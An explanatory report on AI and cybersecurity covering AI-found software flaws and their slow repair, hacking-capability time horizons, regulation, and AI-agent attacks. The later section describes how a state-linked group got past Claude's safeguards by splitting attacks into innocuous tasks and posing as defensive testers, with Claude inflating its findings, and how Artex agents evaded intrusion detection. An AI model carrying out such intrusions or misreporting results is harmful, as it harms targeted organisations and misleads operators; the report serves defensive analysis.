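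The Firefox browser shows what the project was supposed to achieve. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 flaws in Firefox within two weeks earlier in the year. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity. On 21 April, Mozilla released a version with fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The work took more than 100 developers about two months, according to *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026).

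Much of the world's software is open source, meaning that anyone may read and reuse the code. Volunteers maintain a good deal of it, and few projects have 100 developers. Anthropic itself reports flaws to these projects and publishes a ledger of its reports. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has checked that ledger repeatedly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), his November review, judges the findings unimpressive and more than maintainers can handle.

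By 2 November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which 7,349 were in the ledger. Anthropic had marked 217 of those as fixed. It had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, according to Garrity's count, cited in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The rest were duplicates, withdrawn entries and flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 candidates but marked only 15 more flaws as fixed.

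Anthropic (2026) counts more patches than Garrity does. Its dashboard lists 5,087 flaws reported to 680 projects and 629 patched. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Garrity's includes only entries with the status "fixed". The dashboard showed 421 patches in September, so maintainers fixed about 208 flaws in two months by Anthropic's measure, compared with 15 by Garrity's.

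The higher figure is the better measure of repair, but even by that measure the project's record is poor. On 22 May, when the dashboard was new, the security mailing list Openwall (2026) copied its totals of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. The patched share has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a patch has tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of these reports will turn out to be wrong, and many are recent. The dashboard also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find in their own products and fix privately. Anthropic mentions a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks with over five times its usual number of patches. Glasswing may therefore be working much better for companies with paid security staff than for volunteers.

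### Why repair falls behind

The main bottleneck is human checking. Outside security firms working for Anthropic had reviewed only 6,376 of the candidates, about 17%, and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. That percentage includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, so the share of useful finds is lower. To speed this up, Anthropic introduced a scanner in October that maintainers can request for their own projects. Anthropic also sends many reports without an independent check, which leaves the checking to the maintainers.

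Their experiences differ sharply. The maintainer of curl, a data-transfer tool used on a vast number of devices, published 34 of Anthropic's reports. He found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, and he had nine still to assess. Pancake, who maintains the code-analysis tool radare2 as a hobby, received 372 reports in one email and found no false alarms among them. His project's policy is to fix any known vulnerability within 24 hours. More accurate reports would have spared curl's maintainer much of the work, but Pancake's reports were accurate and still left him with 372 flaws to fix.

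Maintainers also have to decide what to repair first, and the model's own severity ratings are little help. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws.

Garrity misreads the rise in duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, from 2 to 1,670 in two months, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic delays reporting them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are stronger evidence for his worry.

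Smaller efforts have done better. Trail of Bits, a security company, has reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases and also submitted fixes. Maintainers have accepted 466 of the fixes, equal to 23% of the potential bugs reported. Cornelißen's own project checks every finding before reporting it and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. That sample is tiny and comes from an interested party, but both cases suggest that maintainers repair more when someone else has done part of the work.

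Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested whether AI could write the patches by giving two frontier models from the first half of 2026 six complex flaws to fix. The models seldom closed every route to a flaw without also changing how the program behaved. Some of their patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, which can be worse than no patch because the maintainer stops looking. The flaws were chosen to be difficult, so the results are weak evidence about routine repairs, and newer models may do better.

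### More known flaws, and how many attackers use

The public catalogue of known software flaws is called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and each entry is a CVE. VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by 13 November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that another tracker had 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Even after forecasters raised their estimate for 2026 in the middle of the year, they expected only about 66,000, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). A researcher at VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. Glasswing accounts for only 442 CVEs, or about 0.5%.

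The count of catalogued flaws can rise without software getting worse, because most of these flaws existed before anyone catalogued them. Maintainers also can't repair a flaw until it is known. The number of flaws that attackers use is a better measure of harm. VulnCheck puts it at about 1.4% of the total and describes that share as steady.

If attackers exploited 1.4% of CVEs in both years, the number of exploited flaws would double with the total, from about 670 of 48,150 in 2025 to about 1,400 of 100,222 in 2026. The real increase is probably smaller, because the share has been steady only recently. It was 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). At that rate, attackers would have begun using roughly 900 flaws in 2025, and 1,400 in 2026 would be an increase of about half.

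*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first six months of the year, 10% more than in the previous six, while the number of publicly catalogued flaws (CVEs) rose by 45%. Exploitation can begin years after a flaw becomes public, so flaws published this year may still add to the total. Of 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted searches, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. These figures cover only detected exploitation.

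### The case that defenders will gain

Software makers can search a program for flaws before they release it, when attackers have no copy. If a model checks every change to the code, some flaws will never reach a customer. A single repair also protects everyone who installs it, and an attacker who was saving that flaw for later can no longer use it against them. Defenders have also had a head start on access, through Glasswing and a $1 billion subsidy for Daybreak users, which Gooding describes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

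Software makers also have their own source code, while an attacker often has only the finished program. This advantage is shrinking. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program operates without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88% of the tasks on its first attempt and 99.2% within four. Makers of open-source software never had this advantage, because attackers can read the code too.

If a program's flaws eventually run out, repeated searching and repair should leave attackers with little to find. Early in 2026 Pancake had fixed everything that OpenAI's Daybreak tools found in radare2, but Mythos then found several hundred more flaws. A program that one model has searched thoroughly may be safe only until a better model arrives, and defenders gain only if they get to use that model first.

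### The case that attackers will gain

Finding a flaw doesn't protect Harrow until someone there installs the patch. The credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. Some systems never get a patch. For example, Harrow's warehouse might depend on a controller whose manufacturer closed ten years ago, and replacing the controller would mean stopping deliveries.

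David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, gave a further reason in September 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his argument that attackers have a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't, so an automated agent can keep trying until it does. Defenders often have no such signal. They also work on systems that people are using, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. A failed repair could leave Harrow's drivers without their routes, whereas a failed attack does the attacker little harm. Someone therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, and Chismon concluded that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can."

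This argument applies strongly to running a network but less so to writing software, because a developer can test a patch on a copy of the program and see whether the exploit still works without putting customers at risk. The NCSC itself is building a system of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks, though Chismon says nobody has yet worked out how to make its autonomous actions safe enough. He advises starting with low-risk work, such as summarising threat intelligence for human analysts.

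The balance between attackers and defenders will probably differ from one organisation to another. Browser makers have large teams and can send updates to their users within days, so AI that finds flaws should help them more than it helps their attackers. Harrow runs other people's software, can't replace its old machines and installs updates late. Until it installs a published patch, attackers can study that patch to find the flaw it fixes. For companies like Harrow, better AI could make things worse for some years even if it eventually makes software safer.

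### Measuring which side is ahead

The number of CVEs and the number of flaws a model finds cannot settle the question, because both rise whether attackers or defenders do the searching. The measures in the table are more informative. The last row comes from Anthropic's dashboard, and the others come from Garrity's report on the first half of 2026. The earlier figure in the first row is calculated from the 10% increase he reports.

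| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Change favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly exploited flaws in six months | about 450 (late 2025) | 495 (early 2026) | Attackers, slightly |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | 194 (2025) | about 200 (early 2026) | Neither |
| Share of exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of publication | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% (early 2026) | Defenders |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (early 2026) | Attackers |
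| Glasswing flaws reported but not patched | about 1,500 (May 2026) | about 4,460 (November 2026) | Attackers |

The third row is the most direct sign of who finds flaws first. If AI were giving attackers a lead in discovery, the share of flaws used before the public knew of them would have risen, but it has fallen. A separate danger is that attackers are using published flaws sooner. The median time to exploitation is now slightly less than the three months that Moody's gives for patching. Garrity concludes that, so far, access to frontier models is more likely to help defenders, which fits the figures on discovery better than those on speed and repair.

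Most of these figures end in June 2026, before the public could use a model as capable as Astra. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks. The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. If attackers are gaining, the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication should climb well above 200 in the second half of 2026. If defenders are gaining, new models should start finding fewer serious flaws in programs that older models have already searched, and the number of reported but unpatched flaws should fall.

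## How fast the ability is growing

Success rates on a single test are a poor guide to how fast models are getting better at hacking. OpenAI's July 2026 model never beat the Zero Energy test, while its September model beat it in every completed run. The improvement is large, but two such results don't give a rate that can be projected forward. To estimate a rate, researchers use the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

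### Calculating a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, introduced the time-horizon method in March 2025 to measure AI models' skill at software engineering, and others have since applied it to hacking. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR estimates time horizons.

METR times software engineers on 228 tasks, usually with about four attempts per task, and uses the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. For the 29% of tasks without valid timings, it uses an expert's estimate instead. Each model then attempts the same tasks several times, with the same instructions and automatic scoring. METR records only whether the model succeeds, not how long it takes.

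For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a human needs for the task, in minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β determines how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the value of t at which log₂(t) = α/β.

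Suppose an invented model has α = 6 and β = 1. The curve gives these success rates:

| Human time | 8 min | 16 min | 32 min | 64 min | 128 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% |

Its 50% horizon is 64 minutes. For the 80% horizon, the left side is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, so log₂(t) is 4.61 and t is about 24 minutes. If the curve were half as steep but still passed through 50% at 64 minutes, the 80% horizon would be about nine minutes. Horizons are therefore comparable only at the same success rate.

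AISI calculates horizons from its hacking puzzles, mostly at an 80% success rate. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that resemble these puzzles and take a human expert 16 minutes. This doesn't mean that the model works for 16 minutes or can do everything a security expert does in that time.

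### Estimated doubling times

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months at both the 50% and the 80% level, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026, it revised the estimate at the 80% level to a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or about 5.9 times a year. Over two years, the horizon would grow 8-fold at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster one.

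Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Extrapolating the faster trend from Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, gives an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes for the best model of April 2026. Mythos Preview instead succeeded on every attempt at every task in the suite that takes a human eight hours or more. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of an even faster trend.

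Other researchers have made similar estimates with different tasks. A Lyptus Research study, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, found that the 50% horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for the best models of early 2026. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an earlier estimate based on five sets of security tasks. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's data on software engineering.

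| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Peters | Hacking | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, from METR's data | Software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

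The two rows for Lyptus Research show how much the starting date matters. The estimates that start in 2024 all fall between four and six months, but this agreement only partly confirms them, because they use the same method and many of the same models. Peters lists weaknesses in his own figure. Each model had one attempt per task, the human times came largely from AI-assisted guesses, and all the longer tasks came from hacking competitions. AISI's February figure does not depend on any one model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

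RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* provides evidence that does not depend on time horizons. RAND gave novices and technically skilled participants eight hours to solve hard capture-the-flag tasks with the best chatbots of August 2025, and both groups found the tasks very difficult. People with no security expertise can now solve all of the tasks with a coding agent. Some of this change comes from the software around the model, because a coding agent runs the commands itself, while the chatbots only gave advice.

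### Training and the software around the model

Training runs that use more computation generally produce more capable models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that the growth of time horizons is proportional to the growth of computation, so if computation grew half as fast, horizons would too. The argument assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, which need computation. The argument would fail if AI systems could speed up AI research without more hardware. The paper tests one of its predictions on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but uses software tasks rather than hacking tasks.

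The evidence that more training computation improves hacking is indirect. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) found a strong correlation between models' general reasoning and their success at hacking puzzles. This makes the link plausible, but a direct comparison of computation with hacking scores would be stronger evidence. Computation is also only a loose guide to how well a particular model can hack. Anthropic's two versions of Mythos Preview were the same model at different stages, yet only the later one completed Cooling Tower.

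Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the successful attempts. It works best where a computer can check the result, as it can in mathematics, programming and hacking. In late 2024, developers began releasing reasoning models, which they train this way to work through a problem at length before answering. AISI's faster trend begins at the same time. The timing suggests that reinforcement learning contributed, but it can't show how much, because developers were also using more computation.

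Agents have clearly become better at recovering from mistakes. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, agents typically solved a puzzle on the first try or not at all, and seldom changed their approach after an error. On Zero Energy, the Astra models tested their own hypotheses and repaired their tools. Fixing a faulty program takes the same persistence, so agents could plausibly have learned it from training on ordinary programming.

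Better software around a model can raise its performance without further training. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites AgentFlow, a project that greatly improved an open-weight model's performance by automatically searching for better agent software. The paper argues that states and organised criminals can build such software, and that everyone else can copy it once someone publishes it. A legal threshold based on training computation would miss this kind of improvement.

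### Token budgets

Models can also do better by working longer. A token is a word or part of a word, and a token budget limits how many tokens a model may read and write in one attempt. Evaluators set budgets to keep tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025 this limit rarely mattered, because many agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from an error long before they reached it.

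AISI and the testing company Irregular checked whether this was still true. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each ran part of its private set of hacking tasks on models released before November 2025 and on models released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each consisting of one action and response. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, AISI also gave the agents a tool that condensed their earlier work.

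The larger token budgets improved the results of both groups of models, but the newer models gained more. They benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual budget and solved some tasks for the first time. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, each adding roughly 5.4 points. If that trend continued, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

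Each further gain therefore costs more than the last, but attempts are still cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive. Irregular's attempts cost under $1 for the easier tasks and close to $100 for a few of the hardest.

An attacker would care less about the success rate than about the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If attempts cost $10 each and one in ten works, each success costs $100. Raising the token budget for each attempt lowers the cost per success at first, because more attempts succeed. Beyond some point the cost rises again, because the extra tokens go to attempts that can no longer succeed. A criminal group that found the budget with the lowest cost per success could keep each attempt at that budget and make more attempts.

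A test with a low token limit understates what a model can do for someone willing to spend more. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. At that study's doubling time of 5.7 months, the fivefold increase in tokens raised the horizon as much as about ten months of progress would.

AISI's doubling times all come from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens. The cap may understate the growth, because newer models benefit more from large budgets. If so, the true doubling time was shorter than 4.7 months. AISI keeps the cap so that it can compare models over time, and because without it the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. On its ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects performance to keep improving beyond that.

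Other skills may not improve with larger token budgets in the same way. METR's results suggest that on some software engineering tasks, larger budgets eventually stop helping. For hacking, however, a test result means little unless the evaluators state the budget. Officials who tested a model with 2 million tokens could conclude that it was harmless when an attacker could achieve much more with it for less than $100.

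### Reasons to doubt the trend

AISI has few long tasks, and the longest takes a human 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks it was tested on that take more than eight hours. At the 95% confidence level, that result alone is compatible with a true success rate as low as 54% on tasks of that kind. The model's 80% horizon could therefore be well below eight hours or far above 12.

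METR has a similar problem. It stopped adding new models to its chart after Claude Mythos in May 2026, so the chart has no point for GPT-6 Astra. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend to longer tasks, leaves out any model whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours. This keeps unreliable measurements out of the calculation, but it also removes the models that would show whether growth has changed.

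Errors in the human timings affect the doubling time only if they differ between short and long tasks. If every task took people twice as long as AISI thinks, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. But AISI has timed only a few people on its six longest tasks. If its timings are right for the short tasks but the long ones take half as long as it believes, an apparent increase from 15 minutes to eight hours would be four doublings instead of five, and a doubling time of 4.7 months would become 5.9 months.

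Doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. They found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They studied software tasks, and hacking may differ. If hacking follows the same pattern, some of the growth that AISI measured in 2025, when Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, was easier to achieve than it looked. The pattern cannot explain the results of Mythos Preview, which solved tasks that take people far longer than 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

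The largest gap is between performance on puzzles and performance against defended networks, because the skills involved improve at different speeds. GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol but was hardly better at evading detection. A short doubling time for puzzles is therefore good evidence that break-ins are getting easier for AI, but it is little help in estimating how long an intruder could remain in a monitored network.

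These uncertainties add up in any long projection. The forecast of highly autonomous hacking systems used a month of human work, or about 167 working hours, as its rough threshold. From the horizon of 3.1 hours in early 2026, a doubling time of 5.7 months reaches that level in late 2028, and the slower trend since 2019 reaches it in late 2030. From the 10.5 hours that GPT-5.3 Codex achieved with more tokens, the faster trend reaches it around the beginning of 2028. These dates span almost three years although they all come from a single study, and none accounts for the jump in April.

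### Official forecasts and what happened

In January 2024, *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expected AI to help attackers mainly with social engineering, which means deceiving people, for example with convincing emails. Sixteen months later, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* expected the most significant development to be in finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. The surge in catalogued flaws during 2026 fits the later forecast well.

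The NCSC's May 2025 assessment was less successful at predicting autonomy. The NCSC called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and said that skilled people would need to stay involved. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25–35%. The NCSC also warned that technical surprise was likely. The forecast may still be strictly correct, because the models that beat Zero Energy started with network access and faced no human defenders. But those models did, without help, much of what the NCSC thought would still need a skilled person.

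According to the same assessment, only highly capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations in the near term, because only they had the money, data and expertise. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy cost a median of $168, so the obstacle for a criminal is the model's safeguards rather than the expense of running it.

AISI was also surprised by the speed of progress, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), although it had direct access to the models and had already shortened its estimated doubling time. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". Academic testers had the same experience. In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reported that models consistently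 failed at long-term planning and complex reverse engineering. By April a model had completed a 32-step attack, and by September another had solved nearly all of a reverse-engineering test.

All these forecasts underestimated progress, which suggests that officials should expect it to be faster than their current estimates imply. They could still overcorrect, since a few misses within two years don't prove a permanent bias. The NCSC has changed its tone. In November 2026, its *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. In December, its blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that their risks had changed.

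### Laws that take years

The European Union took more than three years to bring its AI Act into force, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to August 2024. In that time, a horizon that doubles every eight months grows about 30-fold, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows more than 300-fold. Neither rate can be counted on to hold that long, but legislators who write a law around current models will probably be regulating very different ones when it takes effect.

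A fixed test is especially likely to go out of date. Suppose a law drafted in November 2025 had required government review of any model that could reliably complete eight-hour hacking tasks. Going by AISI's capped tests, no model was close at the time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would have met the condition by the following spring. A few years later, a rule meant to single out a few dangerous models might cover every new frontier model.

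Legislators can avoid this by putting the duties and powers into the law and letting a technical agency revise the tests, but that helps only if the agency can keep up. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, which is longer than one doubling at its February rate, and it learned little from the range about the limits of the Astra models because they never failed. The power to revise the tests would also let the agency change which companies the law affects.

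A single review before release can also go out of date without any change to the model, if someone writes better agent software or users spend more on tokens. At AISI's faster rate, capability could still increase nearly sixfold between yearly reviews. Officials could instead require a new test after any substantial change, and allow for much larger token budgets than are usual at the time.

In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that assumptions about risk can become outdated "in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). This is a reason not to wait for clear proof of harm before starting work on a law, because the ability would double several more times before the law took effect.

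The time horizon is not a measure of harm. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon grows about 2.4-fold in half a year, but attackers began using only 10% more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the half-year before. Defenders have the same models, and RAND points out that tests of attack alone leave out the help that defenders get. A government that restricted models in proportion to their horizons could take a useful tool away from the people who repair software.

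The trend is therefore a stronger argument for adopting revisable rules early than for setting strict limits now. Reporting duties and regular testing would be a relatively small burden if growth slowed, and they would produce the measurements that METR's chart no longer provides. They would be less useful if they came late, because downloadable models match the hacking ability of closed ones within about four to seven months, according to AISI, and a later law cannot recall copies that people have already made.

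## Attacks by criminals and states using AI agents

Most of what is known about how attackers have used AI agents comes from AI developers, which can see how customers use their models, and security firms, which investigate break-ins. Both publish only part of what they know, and their reports help advertise their products. In the autumn of 2026, government agencies also began to report attacks by AI agents, but gave few details.

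### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

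The group had built software that split each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. Claude mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. It relied almost entirely on open-source tools that professional security testers also use.

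People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and what data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Each victim still required human attention, but far less than before, and at those rates one person could supervise roughly 20 to 30 intrusions at once, as long as the decisions didn't all arrive together.

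The operators spent some of that attention checking Claude's results, because it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic described these mistakes as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle has probably shrunk since then, because a year later the Astra models could test their own hypotheses on the Zero Energy range.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic based it on the speed, number and pattern of requests but didn't publish the calculation. It treats a rate of several operations per second as proof of autonomy. That rate shows that nobody was typing the commands, but an ordinary vulnerability scanner can work just as fast. Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude, so its estimate may leave out work that people did elsewhere. The report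 names no victims and lists no technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other companies could search for in their own records.

Anthropic says that it notified the authorities and industry partners, and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. This may have helped the victims, but the public has only Anthropic's account of the attacks. The company had some reason to exaggerate, since its report recommends AI for defence. But it also had to admit that the attackers had fooled its safeguards for long enough to break into several organisations. The general account is credible, but the percentage is reliable only as an indication that AI did most of the work.

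Most misuse that Anthropic finds is less ambitious. It studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to write malware and similar tools, which is closer to getting advice than to launching an autonomous attack. Anthropic expects that the most dangerous attackers will increasingly stand out by the software they build around a model to link the stages of an attack, and less by what they ask the model to do. The espionage group had to build this software itself, but from July 2026 anyone could download something similar.

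### Artex

Artex is an open-source program in which a team of AI agents looks for weaknesses in an organisation's systems and tries to exploit them. A main agent coordinates others that plan or carry out the work, and they all share their findings. Its author intended it for authorised security tests and withdrew it on 8 October, about three months after its release, but others had already copied it. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that modified versions and a paid edition remain in use, and that one copy contained a backdoor for whoever had altered it.

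The best-documented Artex campaign began nine days after the withdrawal. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that a China-linked group ran Artex with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one other commercial model. In 11 days, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Many of these organisations were foreign ministries and other government bodies. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike found extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries, and that the group also compromised a Middle Eastern interior ministry.

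Reports differ on how many of the 200 the group broke into. *ARTEX* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed intruders were active inside nine organisations, and that at least 12 others faced password guessing and searches for login details. The headline of *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) gives 140 compromised targets. The success rate would be below 5% on the first count and about 70% on the second. Nine is the safer minimum because it covers only organisations where CrowdStrike saw what happened after the break-in. In early November, Bot Mutiny noted that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the press coverage it had drawn on cited confirmation from any government or victim.

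*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes many agents still directed by one person. The agents changed course when blocked and avoided machines running intrusion-detection software. In one intrusion, they read about 1.4 billion tokens for planning alone, while AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, since agents reread much of the same text at every step, but the gap suggests that a serious attacker may already be using more tokens than government testers do.

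European officials detected another attack during the same 11 days. According to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026), the first signs appeared at the European Commission on 22 October. Four weeks later, the Commission confirmed that the attack had involved AI tools but didn't name them. Politico reported that CERT-EU, the body responsible for the EU institutions' cyber security, had identified a link to Artex. The FBI says that both criminals and state-sponsored hackers have used Artex widely, so the timing doesn't show that the same group was responsible.

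The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services for more than ten days. Some of the disruption may have come from the Commission's own response, because it took several services offline to protect them. Investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. The case is evidence that attackers use AI, but it does not show that AI can attack a large institution by itself, because the Commission has not said how much the agents did without help.

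According to the FBI's warning, attackers using Artex went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours in some intrusions. Security firms report an average of about 11 hours to reach a similar point after first access. The FBI's figure covers some of the fastest cases rather than an average, but it also includes the time before first access. A company that checks its alerts every morning could miss the whole intrusion.

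### The NCSC's "marked rise"

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), attributes the attacks to "agentic offensive frameworks", meaning programs like Artex that connect an AI model to hacking tools. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Some attacks put services out of action, and others gave the attackers access that an agent or a person could use later.

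According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), none of the weaknesses was new, and the agents' tools gave attackers no new abilities. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) lists weaknesses that include passwords programmers had left in shared code, default passwords nobody had changed, and services that required no login. The NCSC believes that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

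AI agents have made cyberattacks cheaper and more persistent. Suppose Harrow Freight, a haulage company with 400 employees, forgot to change the default password on a warehouse system five years ago. A human hacker would probably never have looked there, because a company that size isn't worth days of searching. An agent can try every address and every password it finds for very little money, then move on to the next company.

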